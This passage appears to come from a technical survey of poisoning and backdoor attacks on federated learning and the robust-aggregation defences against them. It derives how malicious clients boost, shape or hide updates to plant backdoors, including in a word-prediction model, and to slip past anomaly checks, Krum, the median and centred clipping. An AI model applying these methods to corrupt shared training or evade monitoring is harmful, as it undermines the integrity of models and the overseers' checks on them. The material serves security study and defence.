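Timing also affects how long a backdoor lasts. In a word-prediction run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors inserted in the earliest rounds disappeared quickly, while those inserted after round 1,000 tended to last. The derivation suggests the same pattern, since honest updates disrupt the replacement and then overwrite the backdoor when they are large and agree, but not when they mostly cancel out.

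The CIFAR-10 settings probably helped the backdoor last. With η = 1, the server applied a tenth of the honest clients' average update each round, whereas plain averaging would have applied all of it. Honest clients therefore overwrote the backdoor slowly, while the attacker scaled up the malicious update to offset the same reduction.

Giving the attacker all the images with the backdoor feature also helped the attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues acknowledge that the model forgets the backdoor faster if honest clients hold similar images. Sun and colleagues allowed honest clients to hold correctly labelled examples of the backdoor inputs. They used digits handwritten by 3,383 people and tried to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. In tests where the attacker also had to stay within a norm-clipping bound, the attack became harder as the number of targeted writers rose from 10 to 50.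 They say this is because a varied backdoor competes with the main task for the model's capacity and because honest clients' examples can correct it.

### Hiding a boosted update

A server that can inspect individual updates should notice one that is 100 times its normal size. Secure aggregation prevents this inspection, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues also considered a server that could somehow do both. Their general method, constrain-and-scale, builds evasion into the attacker's training. X is trained to minimise

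α × (task loss) + (1 − α) × (anomaly penalty)

The task loss is the model's error on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples, because the attacker wants the model to do well on both. The anomaly penalty is whatever the server measures, for example the distance between X and G. The attacker is assumed to know which measure the server uses, since a defence should not depend on keeping its method secret.

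The number α sets the trade-off. At α = 1 the attacker ignores detection, and near α = 0 it submits something close to G with no backdoor. In the one-weight model, let the task loss be (x − 0.8)² and the penalty (x − 0.5)². The combined loss is smallest at

x = 0.8α + 0.5(1 − α)

With α = 1, this gives a weight of 0.8 and an update of 30. With α = 0.5, it gives a weight of 0.65 and an update of 15. Whether the backdoor works at 0.65 depends on the weight at which the model's answer changes. A real network has many weights, so training may find another backdoored model that scores better on the server's measure.

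Their simpler method, train-and-scale, omits the penalty. The attacker trains X until it converges and then boosts the update only as far as the server's limit on length, S:

β = S / (length of X − G)

If S is 15 in the same example, then β is 50 and the weight again ends at 0.65. Two malicious clients in that round could each send 15 and complete the replacement.

The methods give the same answer here because a single weight leaves no choice of direction for the update. In larger models, train-and-scale changes only the update's length, while constrain-and-scale can also change which weights move. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that train-and-scale worked better against simple checks on length, and that constrain-and-scale worked better against a server that compared the angle between each submitted model and G.

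The update's length also depends on what the backdoor is. Bagdasaryan and colleagues changed one word at a time in the pasta sentence and measured the update required for a high attack success rate:

| Last word of the trigger | Word to predict | Length of update |
|---|---|---|
| is | palatable | 89.5 |
| is | delicious | 53.3 |
| looks | delicious | 45.7 |
| is | amazing | 37.3 |
| tastes | delicious | 26.7 |

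A backdoor with a rare trigger and a common continuation needs the smallest change to the model, because there is less established behaviour to override. In the Reddit data, the trigger word "is" occurs 8.6 million times and "tastes" about 11,000 times, while the continuation "amazing" occurs over a million times and "palatable" about 1,000. A limit on the length of updates will therefore block some backdoors and let others through.

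The diversity of honest clients limited other checks. With five malicious clients among 100, the attacker kept its word-prediction updates within the normal range of lengths and still reached a 50% attack success rate. Comparing the directions of updates did not expose the attacker either, because honest updates were almost at right angles to one another and boosting an update does not change its direction.

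The server could instead test each submitted model and reject any with low accuracy. To see how this would affect training, Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran 100 more rounds on a CIFAR-10 model that had already reached 91% accuracy. During those rounds, 28 of the 100 clients submitted at least one model with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. Averaging had been compensating for these poor local models, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that excluding every client that submitted one would have left a poor shared model.

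### Boosting only the backdoor part

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) also had a single malicious client boost its update, but they wanted the attack to work while the model was still far from convergence. In that setting, it matters which part of the update the client boosts.

Suppose ten clients have equal weight, and the nine honest clients each send 0.1 for some parameter. The malicious client's intended change to the model is 0.13, made up of 0.1 of ordinary progress and 0.03 for the backdoor. If it multiplies the whole 0.13 by ten, the average is (0.9 + 1.3)/10 = 0.22, which overshoots the intended 0.13. If it multiplies only the backdoor part, it sends 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and the average is (0.9 + 0.4)/10 = 0.13, so the model makes its normal progress and receives the whole backdoor change. Near convergence, the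 ordinary part is close to zero and the two approaches give almost the same result.

The main test used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing and shoes, with ten clients that all took part in every round. The attacker wanted the model to classify one picture of a sandal as a sneaker. With plain boosting, the model still converged to good overall accuracy, but after round 3 it classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence. Data poisoning did not have this effect, even with 1,000 mislabelled copies of the picture.

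Bhagoji and colleagues then considered a server that ran two checks on each client's update. In the first, the server tested the client's model on validation data and flagged it if its accuracy was at least 10 percentage points below that of the model built from the other updates. Plain boosting always failed this check. In the second, the server compared the update's distances from the others with the distances among honest updates.

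The first version of the attack added both checks to the attacker's loss. One term measured error on the attacker's ordinary data, and another measured distance from the honest clients' average update in the previous round, since the current round's updates were not available to the attacker. The attack still worked, but its update passed the accuracy check in only 10 of 15 rounds.

Alternating minimisation trains for the backdoor and for stealth in separate steps. In each pass over its data, the attacker takes steps towards the backdoor, boosts the resulting change, and then trains for ordinary accuracy and closeness to the honest clients. It repeats this until both losses are low enough. The separation lets the attacker take more steps for stealth, which is the harder goal. The shared model made the chosen error with high confidence from round 2. The attacker's own model had validation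 accuracy close to the shared model's, and its distances from the other clients overlapped with the range among honest clients.

The same group also tried to account for the sum of the honest clients' updates, which model replacement leaves out. The attacker can estimate this sum by assuming that honest clients will move the model as they did when the attacker last took part. Subtracting the estimate from the malicious update, as in the replacement formula, did not help and harmed convergence. Starting the malicious training from the predicted shared model worked better. With alternating minimisation, this raised the model's confidence in the wrong label in round 3 from 0.34 to 0.89.

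Changing the label of one picture, as these attacks did, is much easier than making a model misread every car with racing stripes. In Bhagoji and colleagues' technical report, plain boosting lowered the model's overall accuracy when the attacker targeted ten pictures, though alternating minimisation avoided most of that loss. Their setup was harder for the attacker in one respect, because the honest clients had IID data, which should make a malicious update easier to spot.

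### The dispute over boosting and forgetting

The two groups disagree about whose attack came first and whose works. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe the Bhagoji attack as a modified version of their own attack that appeared several months after their early draft. Bhagoji and colleagues call the two projects concurrent and independent.

Bhagoji and colleagues boost only the backdoor part of the update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that this amounts to a higher learning rate on the backdoor examples and causes catastrophic forgetting, so the attacker would have to take part in every round to keep the backdoor in place. They recommend training the backdoored model with a low learning rate and then boosting the whole update. They also say that Bhagoji and colleagues' attack works only on small networks. Bhagoji and colleagues reply that boosting the whole update is ineffective before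 the model has converged.

One result in Bhagoji and colleagues' technical report fits the criticism. When they increased the number of clients to 100 and selected ten per round, the backdoor was missing in some rounds without the attacker, although it was present at the end of training. But this does not show that the boosted steps caused the backdoor to disappear. The run lasted at most 50 rounds, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoors also faded quickly when they were inserted early in training. The honest clients also held other pictures of sandals with correct labels, which would tend to undo the change under either method.

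Bagdasaryan and colleagues did plant backdoors in early rounds, though these rarely lasted, so the claim that replacement is ineffective before convergence is too strong. Their claim about small networks is harder to judge, since Bhagoji and colleagues tested only small ones. Neither paper compares the two attacks on the same model and data with the same selection of clients, so these experiments don't settle how boosting affects forgetting.

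### Krum and the median against backdoors

Both groups found that Krum could make a backdoor easier to plant. Krum selects one client's update instead of averaging, so if it selects the attacker's update, other clients' updates don't dilute it. In the one-weight example, if Krum selected an update of 0.3 and the server applied it in full, the weight would change as much as it would from an update of 30 under averaging.

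Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this with 1,000 clients in a round. The honest updates were widely scattered, while the attacker's clients all submitted the same model, close to G, and so formed an unusually tight group. Krum favours updates with near neighbours, so even a tiny fraction of malicious clients gave the attacker's model a high chance of being selected. They argue that Multi-Krum is similarly vulnerable, although the attacker must again boost its update because the server averages several updates.

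Bhagoji and colleagues backdoored a model with only one malicious client in ten. When they used alternating minimisation, Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds, and the final model was accurate apart from the backdoor. When they dropped the stealth goal, Krum selected the malicious update in 34 rounds, but the model's overall accuracy collapsed, so the attack disrupted training instead of hiding a backdoor in a useful model.

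Bagdasaryan and colleagues accept that the coordinate-wise median blocks model replacement, because a boosted value, however large, only takes a place at one end of the sorted list. But they object that it lowers accuracy. Without any attack, their word-prediction model reached 19.3% accuracy under averaging and 16.2% under median-based aggregation. They attribute the loss to discarding the contributions of unusual clients.

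Bhagoji and colleagues planted their single-picture backdoor under median aggregation without scaling up the malicious update, and the model misclassified the picture with confidence near 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. Alternating minimisation failed against the same aggregation rule. The median stops large values from dominating, but an unscaled malicious value can lie among the honest ones and still shift the median.

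## Small shifts inside the honest spread (2019–2021)

The more the honest clients disagree, the further a malicious value can move the median without standing out. In *A Little Is Enough*, Moran Baruch, Gilad Baruch and Yoav Goldberg calculated how large a shift this disagreement can hide. Their attack shifts every parameter a little, in the same direction round after round, whereas earlier attacks on robust rules made a large change to at least one parameter.

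### Deriving the largest shift

For each parameter, the attacker estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest clients' values. If the data are IID, its own clients' honest updates can serve as the sample. Every malicious client then sends

μ − zσ

This is the common form of a crafted update, with the reversed standard deviation as the direction and z as the perturbation size.

The attacker wants the largest z for which its value still ends up as the median. A majority of n clients is ⌊n/2⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. The attacker supplies f of them, so it needs

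s = ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 − f

honest clients whose values are even lower than its own. If honest values follow a normal distribution, a share 1 − Φ(z) of them lies below μ − zσ, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Since there are n − f honest clients, the attacker needs (n − f) × (1 − Φ(z)) to be at least s. The largest z that satisfies this is given by

Φ(z) = (n − f − s) / (n − f)

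For 50 clients, the formula gives:

| Malicious clients | Honest clients needed further out | Φ(z) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 24/40 = 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 24 | 2 | 24/26 = 0.92 | 1.43 |

With 24 malicious clients, the server's sorted list should start with two honest values, followed by the 24 malicious values and the other 24 honest ones. Positions 25 and 26 are both malicious, so the median is the value the attacker sent.

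Suppose μ = 0.05 and σ = 0.1. The 24 clients send 0.05 − 0.143 = −0.093, and the parameter moves the wrong way. Ten clients can go no lower than 0.025, which halves the parameter's progress. But the mean gradient μ shrinks as training converges, while the noise from each client's random choice of examples remains. Once μ falls to 0.02, even ten clients can send a negative value, 0.02 − 0.025 = −0.005.

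Zhang and colleagues give the formula in this form. The first version of *A Little Is Enough* divided by n instead of n − f and got z = 1.75 for 24 malicious clients. This value is slightly too large, because on average only one of the 26 honest clients would lie beyond 1.75σ and the attack needs two.

The same updates can also evade Krum. If honest values vary independently with the same σ, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2dσ², as in the √d argument, and the squared distance from a malicious update to an honest one is about (1 + z²)dσ². These are equal at z = 1. But the malicious clients all send the same update, so with ten of them among 51 clients, nine of the 39 distances in a malicious update's score are zero, and Krum selects it.

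The attack exploits a weakness in each stage of Bulyan. The first stage, Krum, lets the malicious updates through, and they then make up a larger share of the updates in the second stage. If 12 of 51 clients are malicious, their updates can be 12 of the 27 that remain. The formula allows a z of about 1.1 for those 27 updates, compared with 0.36 for the original 51.

### Damage and backdoors

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg tested the attack on small networks trained by 51 clients on MNIST and CIFAR-10. To see how much harm a shift could do, they first had every client shift every parameter by half a standard deviation under plain averaging. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the larger drop on CIFAR-10 to the harder task, where clients disagree more and the standard deviation is therefore larger.

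They then made about 20% of the clients malicious on CIFAR-10, each shifting its values by one standard deviation. The reported falls are relative to the original 59.6%:

| Rule | Relative fall | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The trimmed mean in this test averages the n − 2f values nearest the median. It and the other robust rules did worse than plain averaging because averaging dilutes small shifts. If 24% of clients shift their updates by 1.5σ, the average moves by only 0.36σ. A robust rule that discards honest values and keeps malicious ones gives the attacker more influence. Krum was the most vulnerable because it applies a single update. It lost a third of its accuracy with 5% of clients malicious. But a server could hardly go back to averaging, because one client with a large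 update would then control the result.

The experiments used a z of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on MNIST, which are larger shifts than the derivation allows. For 10 to 12 malicious clients among 51, the formula gives a z of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, and the first version's formula gives at most 0.6. The experiments therefore show that the defences failed against modest shifts, but they don't measure the damage from shifts small enough to be hidden according to the formula.

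The attack can also plant a backdoor. The attacker adapts constrain-and-scale, training on backdoor examples while penalizing each parameter's distance from the honest mean, measured in units of zσ. Training can therefore move a parameter further when honest clients' values for it vary more. The attacker then clips any value outside the range from μ − zσ to μ + zσ to the nearest end of that range.

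In the main backdoor tests, 12 of the 51 clients were malicious and z was only 0.2. The trigger was a bright 5-by-5-pixel square in the corner of an image. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Rule | Main-task accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 52.5% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 51.9% | 84.3% |

Averaging again diluted the attack. But in a separate MNIST test with larger shifts, the attack had a 100% success rate under plain averaging and left main-task accuracy at 95.6%. Under the robust rules, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by four to eight points. *A Little Is Enough* says this loss is unlikely to arouse suspicion when the server is training for a new task and the expected accuracy is unknown. The loss would be easier to detect with an attack-free run for comparison.

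### Inner-product manipulation

A month later, Cong Xie, Sanmi Koyejo and Indranil Gupta published *Fall of Empires*, which attacks the same rules in a different way. The proofs for Krum and the median bound the distance between the server's result and the true gradient. But for training to make progress, the result must also point in roughly the right direction. This can be checked with the inner product of the two vectors, which is calculated by multiplying them parameter by parameter and adding up the products. If the inner product is negative, the vectors point more than 90 degrees apart, and a small training step using the server's result increases the model's error.

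Limiting how far the aggregated gradient can be from the true gradient does not guarantee that the two have the same sign. If the true gradient is 5 and the error is at most 1, the aggregate must be positive. Near convergence, the true gradient may be only 0.1, and an error of 1 can make the aggregate negative.

In inner-product manipulation, each malicious client sends −ε times the honest mean. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) expresses both this attack and the previous one as the honest mean plus a multiple of a chosen direction. For inner-product manipulation, the direction is the negative of the honest mean, so a multiple of 1.1 corresponds to ε = 0.1.

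Under plain averaging, this attack works like sign flipping. Training reverses only when ε exceeds (n − f)/f, and a smaller ε only slows it. With 5 malicious clients among 25, ε must exceed 4, but with 11 it only has to exceed 14/11, or about 1.27.

A large ε works best against the median. Suppose three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two malicious clients send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which is within the honest range, as guaranteed, but has the wrong sign. *Fall of Empires* proves that if there is one fewer malicious client than honest clients, the attacker can reverse the median on average when every parameter's mean gradient is smaller than σ/√(n − f − 1). With 12 malicious clients among 25, that threshold is about 0.29σ.

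Krum rejects an update that is far from the honest ones, so here the attacker needs a small ε. In another example from the paper, six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three malicious clients all send −0.1. Each score covers four neighbours. For a malicious update, two of these are identical copies and the other two are the honest values 0 and 0.02:

0 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.0144 = 0.0244

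The best honest score belongs to the value 0, whose neighbours are 0.02 and the three malicious updates:

0.0004 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.0304

Krum therefore applies −0.1, although the honest mean is about 0.22. The malicious clients succeed because their updates are identical to one another and close to the honest ones.

The theorem for Krum generalises this example under demanding conditions. When n is 2f + 3, the fewest clients Krum permits, the theorem's guarantee of success requires, among other things, more than 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2 honest clients. For ε = 0.1, that means more than 884. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the example with six honest clients shows.

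The experiments trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients and averaged the results of ten runs. The attack started after a period of normal training. Against the median, 12 malicious clients made training fail with ε at 0.1 and at 10. Even sending zeros stopped progress. Against Krum, 11 malicious clients made training fail with ε at 0.1, 0.5 and 1, but not at 10. The paper shows these results as curves, without final accuracy figures.

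*Fall of Empires* also explains why these rules had done better in their original tests. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum against reversed gradients scaled to a large length, which Krum is good at rejecting. Yin and colleagues had flipped labels, which probably put malicious values on both sides of the honest ones, so that they partly cancelled out. The attackers in *Fall of Empires* controlled 44% to 48% of the clients, which gave them a great deal of power. Its experiments show that a guarantee covering nearly half the clients being malicious doesn't ensure that training makes progress in that case, but they provide little evidence about an attacker with a few per cent of the clients.

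### Why small errors accumulate

A shift that fits inside the honest spread does little harm in one round. Its effect builds up over many rounds because it points the same way each time, while honest noise changes direction. Suppose each round adds a bias of 0.1 and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. After 100 rounds, the total bias is 10 and the total noise is typically about 10. After 10,000 rounds, the bias is 1,000 and the noise is typically about 100.

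Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Byzantines can also Learn from History* by running the attack from *A Little Is Enough* against the trimmed mean, but reversing the sign of the shift every other round. Each shift was as large as before, yet training converged normally. In the ordinary attack, successive shifts were almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.94, where 1 means identical directions. The standard deviations of honest updates change slowly during training, so the shifts aligned without the attacker having to arrange it.

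Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that no rule can fully prevent such errors unless it uses information about which client sent which update in earlier rounds. Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean do not use this information. The proof constructs two training problems that a server without memory cannot distinguish.

In a simple numerical example, two training problems each use a model with one parameter, x. In the first problem, every client is honest. A client usually computes the gradient x, but one time in a hundred it draws an unusual example and computes x − 10. The average gradient is x − 0.1, so the best model has x = 0.1. In the second problem, the honest clients always compute x, so the best model has x = 0, but a few malicious clients send x − 10 about as often as the rare gradient appears in the first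 problem.

In any round, the server receives the same mixture of values in both problems. If it uses the unusual gradients, it gets the second problem wrong, and if it discards them, it gets the first wrong. More rounds don't help unless the server records which client sent each gradient. With those records it could tell the problems apart, because the unusual gradients come from every client in turn in the first problem and always from the same few clients in the second.

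The theorem shows that the unavoidable error is at least roughly (f/n) × σ²/k, where σ is the standard deviation of a gradient and k measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. For any fixed k, this proves only that the error cannot fall to zero, although the paper describes the consequence as eventual divergence. The lower bound grows without limit as k approaches zero. The theorem also requires f, the number of malicious clients, to be at least 4 × (1 + log t) over t rounds, or about 32 for 1,000 rounds. It therefore doesn't cover the experiments with five malicious clients, though the same mechanism may be at work there.

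### Client momentum and centred clipping

To make small persistent shifts visible, Karimireddy and colleagues have each client send a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

new momentum = r × old momentum + (1 − r) × current gradient

Here r is a number between 0 and 1. With r = 0.9 the average reaches back about ten rounds, and with r = 0.99 about a hundred. Honest clients' noise largely cancels over that time, but a constant malicious shift does not.

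If gradients vary independently around a steady mean with standard deviation σ, the momentum vectors have standard deviation σ√((1 − r)/(1 + r)), which is about 0.07σ for r = 0.99. Ten malicious clients among 50 could hide a shift of 0.25σ among raw gradients, but among momentum vectors the same shift is about 3.5 standard deviations from the mean.

An attacker can recalculate σ from the momentum vectors and shrink its shift to match, but the attack then loses most of its power. In the earlier example with μ = 0.05 and σ = 0.1, 24 malicious clients could push the median to −0.093. With r = 0.99, the standard deviation falls to about 0.007, and by the same formula they can push the median only to about 0.04, so the parameter still moves in the right direction.

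The second part of the defence is centred clipping. The server starts from its previous result, v, and measures how far each client's momentum is from it. It shortens any difference longer than a radius τ to length τ and adds the average difference to v:

new result = v + average of the clipped differences

Suppose the reference value v is 1.0, the clipping threshold τ is 0.5, and the clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −10. Their differences from v are −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and −11. Clipping turns the last into −0.5, so the average difference is −0.06 and the result is 0.94. The honest average is 1.05 and the plain mean is −1.16. The fifth client can contribute at most 0.1 to the average difference in either direction, whatever it sends.

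Centred clipping lets honest clients with unusual data keep some influence. In the earlier rare-word example, where four clients send 0 and one sends 5, the median gives 0. Centred clipping with v = 0 and τ = 0.5 gives 0.1, so the model starts to learn the word. Karimireddy and colleagues showed this advantage with no attacker present, using an MNIST dataset in which each digit class was half as common as the one before. Krum, the median and the geometric median learned only the two most common classes and stalled near 75% accuracy, while centred clipping and the trimmed mean avoided this limit.

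Their convergence theorem bounds the average squared length of the gradient over T rounds by about σ√((1 + f)/(nT)), ignoring constants. The bound goes to zero as T grows, so there is no longer a permanent error. But the ignored constants are large. The robustness bound for centred clipping contains a factor of 4,000 and applies only when at most 10% of clients are malicious.

The experiments went beyond that limit. They used 25 clients to train ResNet-20, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. Momentum improved most of the rules, and centred clipping with momentum was the best combination in almost every test. It came close to attack-free training against both 2019 attacks. The number of malicious clients is unclear. The main text gives 5, or 11 for inner-product manipulation, while the appendix gives 11 for every attack. The appendix also states a z of about 1.06, which fits 11 malicious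 clients, whereas 5 would give 0.25.

The defence also needs the malicious clients to stay the same from round to round. If an attacker can use different clients each round, the impossibility result applies to every rule, including those with memory. *Fall of Empires* assumes such an attacker, and its experiments replaced a new random set of honest gradients each round. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, which is realistic for a group of hospitals. Registration doesn't solve the problem for phones, which may each take part in only two or three rounds, far too few for momentum to average out much noise.

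### A counter-attack on centred clipping

Centred clipping measures every update from the previous round's result, v. The server sends out its model each round, so a malicious client that knows the learning rate can calculate v by comparing two successive models. Özfatura and colleagues based an attack on this.

The older attacks place their updates near the current honest mean, which usually lies some distance from v. The server may then clip the update, and part of what remains is honest progress from v towards the current mean. The new attack sends v plus a perturbation shorter than τ, so the server does not clip it, and no part of the update helps training.

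The perturbation is roughly at right angles to v. If v = (3, 4) and τ = 1, a malicious client can send (3, 4) + (−0.8, 0.6) = (2.2, 4.6). If one client in five does this, the server's result shifts sideways by 0.2, and the shifted result becomes the centre for the next round. Momentum helps the attacker because it makes v change slowly, so perturbations at right angles to v point in nearly the same direction from round to round and accumulate.

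Checking angles wouldn't solve the problem. In one setting with r = 0.9, the malicious updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 with v, while the honest average had only 0.2, so a server that rejected updates pointing away from v would reject honest ones first.

Özfatura and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with ResNet-20, IID data and 5 malicious clients among 25. With centred clipping at τ = 1, the final accuracies were:

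| Attack | No momentum | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Little Is Enough* | 36.9% | 80.1% | 84.6% |
| Inner-product manipulation | 68.3% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Attack on the clipping centre | 22.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

In the first two rows, momentum restored most of the accuracy lost to the older attacks. With heavy momentum, the model was about 36 points less accurate under the new attack than under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. The trimmed mean with the same momentum did better, at 65.9%, but the new attack was designed to target centred clipping.

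The damage grew sharply with the number of malicious clients. With r = 0.99, one malicious client among 25 left accuracy at 85.1%, two at 79.6% and three at 65.9%. The main version of the attack assumes full knowledge of the honest updates, but a version that used only v was also effective.

Özfatura and colleagues also found that a model trained with centred clipping could fail to learn even when every client was honest. This happened with non-IID data, a small radius and r = 0.99. Karimireddy and colleagues had reported that centred clipping worked across a wide range of radii, but they varied the radius without momentum. Momentum already makes each round's change small, and Özfatura and colleagues suspect that tight clipping then leaves too little of it.

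Their repair makes the centre harder to predict. The server sorts clients by how closely their updates align with v and forms small groups that each mix similar and dissimilar clients. It then clips one group's average at a time and moves the centre after each group, so an attacker who knows v no longer knows which centre will be used to clip its own group's average. With r = 0.9, this brought accuracy close to the attack-free level on CIFAR-10. However, the tests used attacks designed for a fixed centre or for other rules, so they don't show how well the repair would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

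## Perturbations found by optimisation (2020–2021)

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, treated the malicious update as the solution to an optimisation problem. In every round, the attacker simulates the server's aggregation rule and searches for the update that does the most harm under it. The other attacks of 2019 use the same formula whatever rule the server runs.

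### Pushing each parameter backwards

Let w be the shared model the server would produce without the attack, and w′ the model it produces with it. For each parameter, let s be +1 if honest training would raise it in this round and −1 if honest training would lower it. The attacker chooses its f updates to maximise

sum over all parameters of s × (w − w′)

Suppose honest training would move two parameters from (0, 0) to (0.3, −0.2), so s is (+1, −1). If the attack makes the server produce (−0.1, 0.1), the first parameter ends 0.4 too low and the second 0.3 too high, for a total of 0.7. Fang and colleagues also tried maximising the distance between w and w′ regardless of direction. That version did well against Krum but much worse against the trimmed mean and the median.

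Krum is hard to optimise against because a small change in one update can make the server select a different client's update. Fang and colleagues therefore restrict the malicious update to the form −λ × s, which moves every parameter backwards by the same amount λ. The attacker looks for the largest λ at which Krum still selects this update.

As in the 2019 attacks on Krum, the other malicious clients help by sending nearly identical copies, which keeps the update's score low.

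Krum's scoring also limits λ. In a model with d parameters, the update −λ × s has length λ√d. Krum selects this update only if its score is no higher than the best honest score, so at least one honest update must lie fairly close to it. The length of that honest update is also limited, and adding the two limits gives an upper limit on λ√d, and therefore on λ. The attacker starts from this limit and halves λ until the simulated Krum selects the malicious update.

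For the trimmed mean, Fang and colleagues prove that a simple attack is optimal. If honest training would raise a parameter, the malicious clients send values below every honest value, and if honest training would lower it, they send values above every honest value. Suppose eight honest clients send

−0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8

which average 0.15, and two malicious clients send −0.6. A server that trims two values from each end discards both malicious values, but it also discards 0.7 and 0.8. The remaining six average −0.05, so the parameter moves the wrong way even though no malicious value entered the average. The same attack lowers the median from 0.15 to 0. Sending −600 instead of −0.6 would change neither result, so the attacker can stay close to the honest range.

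All this assumes full knowledge of the honest updates. With partial knowledge, the attacker trains honestly on its own clients' data and uses the results to estimate s. In one MNIST test, the estimate had the right sign for 72% of parameters with 50 clients and 76% with 100. Against the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker sends values three to four standard deviations from its estimated mean, which probably lie outside the honest range. Against Krum, it looks for a λ for which Krum would select the malicious update if the attacker's own clients' honest updates were the only honest ones.

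### The error rates

Fang and colleagues tested the attacks with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The data were non-IID, with half the images of each class going to one group of clients. The table gives error rates, the share of test inputs that the final model gets wrong, for small networks on MNIST and for ResNet-20 on CH-MNIST, a set of tissue images from colorectal cancer patients.

| Data and rule | No attack | Label flipping | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
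|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| MNIST, median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |
| CH-MNIST, Krum | 29% | 43% | 73% | 81% |
| CH-MNIST, trimmed mean | 17% | 37% | 69% | 69% |
| CH-MNIST, median | 17% | 17% | 57% | 63% |

Random guessing would give an error rate of about 90% on MNIST and 88% on the eight tissue classes. Krum again did worst. Attacks with partial knowledge were nearly as effective as those with full knowledge in most rows.

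Some of the damage depends on which model the server keeps. On MNIST, when the server kept the best model from any round, the error rate under the partial-knowledge attack was 11% instead of 28% with the median, but still 69% with Krum. Training error kept falling during the attack, so monitoring it for sudden rises would have shown nothing unusual.

The attacks began to have a clear effect when 10% to 15% of clients were malicious. They worked less well when the attacker guessed the wrong aggregation rule. With logistic regression on MNIST, an attack designed for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum, while one designed for Krum raised the trimmed mean's error rate only from 12% to 15%.

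Fang and colleagues also compared their method with a data-poisoning attack that took ten days on a graphics processor to generate 240 poisoned examples for a 6,000-image subset of MNIST. These examples raised the error rate from 10% to 16% in centralised training, but from 12% to at most 13% in federated training with the trimmed mean. Model poisoning with partial knowledge raised the federated error rate to 27%. This is evidence that model poisoning is stronger, but the comparison covers only one data-poisoning method on a small problem.

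### Searching for the largest perturbation

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr argue that Fang and colleagues' approximations make their attacks much less damaging than they could be. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr try to maximise the distance between the honest average and the server's result. Gradient methods can't easily solve this problem because most of the robust rules are not differentiable, so the two researchers fix the direction p in the common form, honest average + γ × p, and search only for γ.

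When the attacker knows the server's aggregation rule, the search for γ depends on that rule. For Krum, the attacker looks for the largest γ at which the server selects the malicious update. For Multi-Krum and Bulyan, it looks for the largest γ at which all f malicious updates enter the selected set, displacing honest ones. For the trimmed mean and the median, it looks for the γ that moves the result furthest from the average of the honest updates.

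An attacker who doesn't know the rule needs a substitute for it. Most rules discard or weaken updates that lie far from the others, so Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use distance limits taken from the honest updates themselves:

- Min-max uses the largest γ at which the malicious update's greatest distance from any honest update is no more than the greatest distance between two honest updates.
- Min-sum uses the largest γ at which the sum of squared distances from the malicious update to all honest ones is no more than the highest such sum for any honest update.

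Suppose three honest clients send the gradients (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose average is (1, 0). If the perturbation direction is (−1, 0), the malicious update is (1 − γ, 0).

The two honest gradients furthest apart are (1, 1) and (1, −1), at a distance of 2. The malicious update is √(γ² + 1) away from each of them. Min-max therefore requires

√(γ² + 1) ≤ 2

which gives γ = √3, or about 1.73, and the update (−0.73, 0).

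For min-sum, the malicious update's squared distances add up to γ² + 2(γ² + 1) = 3γ² + 2. The honest gradient (1, 0) has a sum of 1 + 1 = 2, and each of the others has a sum of 1 + 4 = 5. The condition is

3γ² + 2 ≤ 5

which gives γ = 1 and the update (0, 0).

If one such client joins the three honest ones under plain averaging, the first parameter moves by (3 − 0.73)/4 = 0.57 under min-max and 3/4 = 0.75 under min-sum, instead of 1. Neither attack would affect the coordinate-wise median here, because all three honest clients send exactly 1 for the first parameter. An update that stays within a distance limit may therefore have no effect on a rule the attacker hasn't simulated.

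The min-sum condition lets the malicious update lie as far from the honest average as the most distant honest update does, which is 1 in this example. Min-sum is not always stricter than min-max, although Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe it that way. In the earlier rare-word example, where honest clients send 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, an attacker pushing downwards from the average of 1 can reach 0 under min-max and −3 under min-sum.

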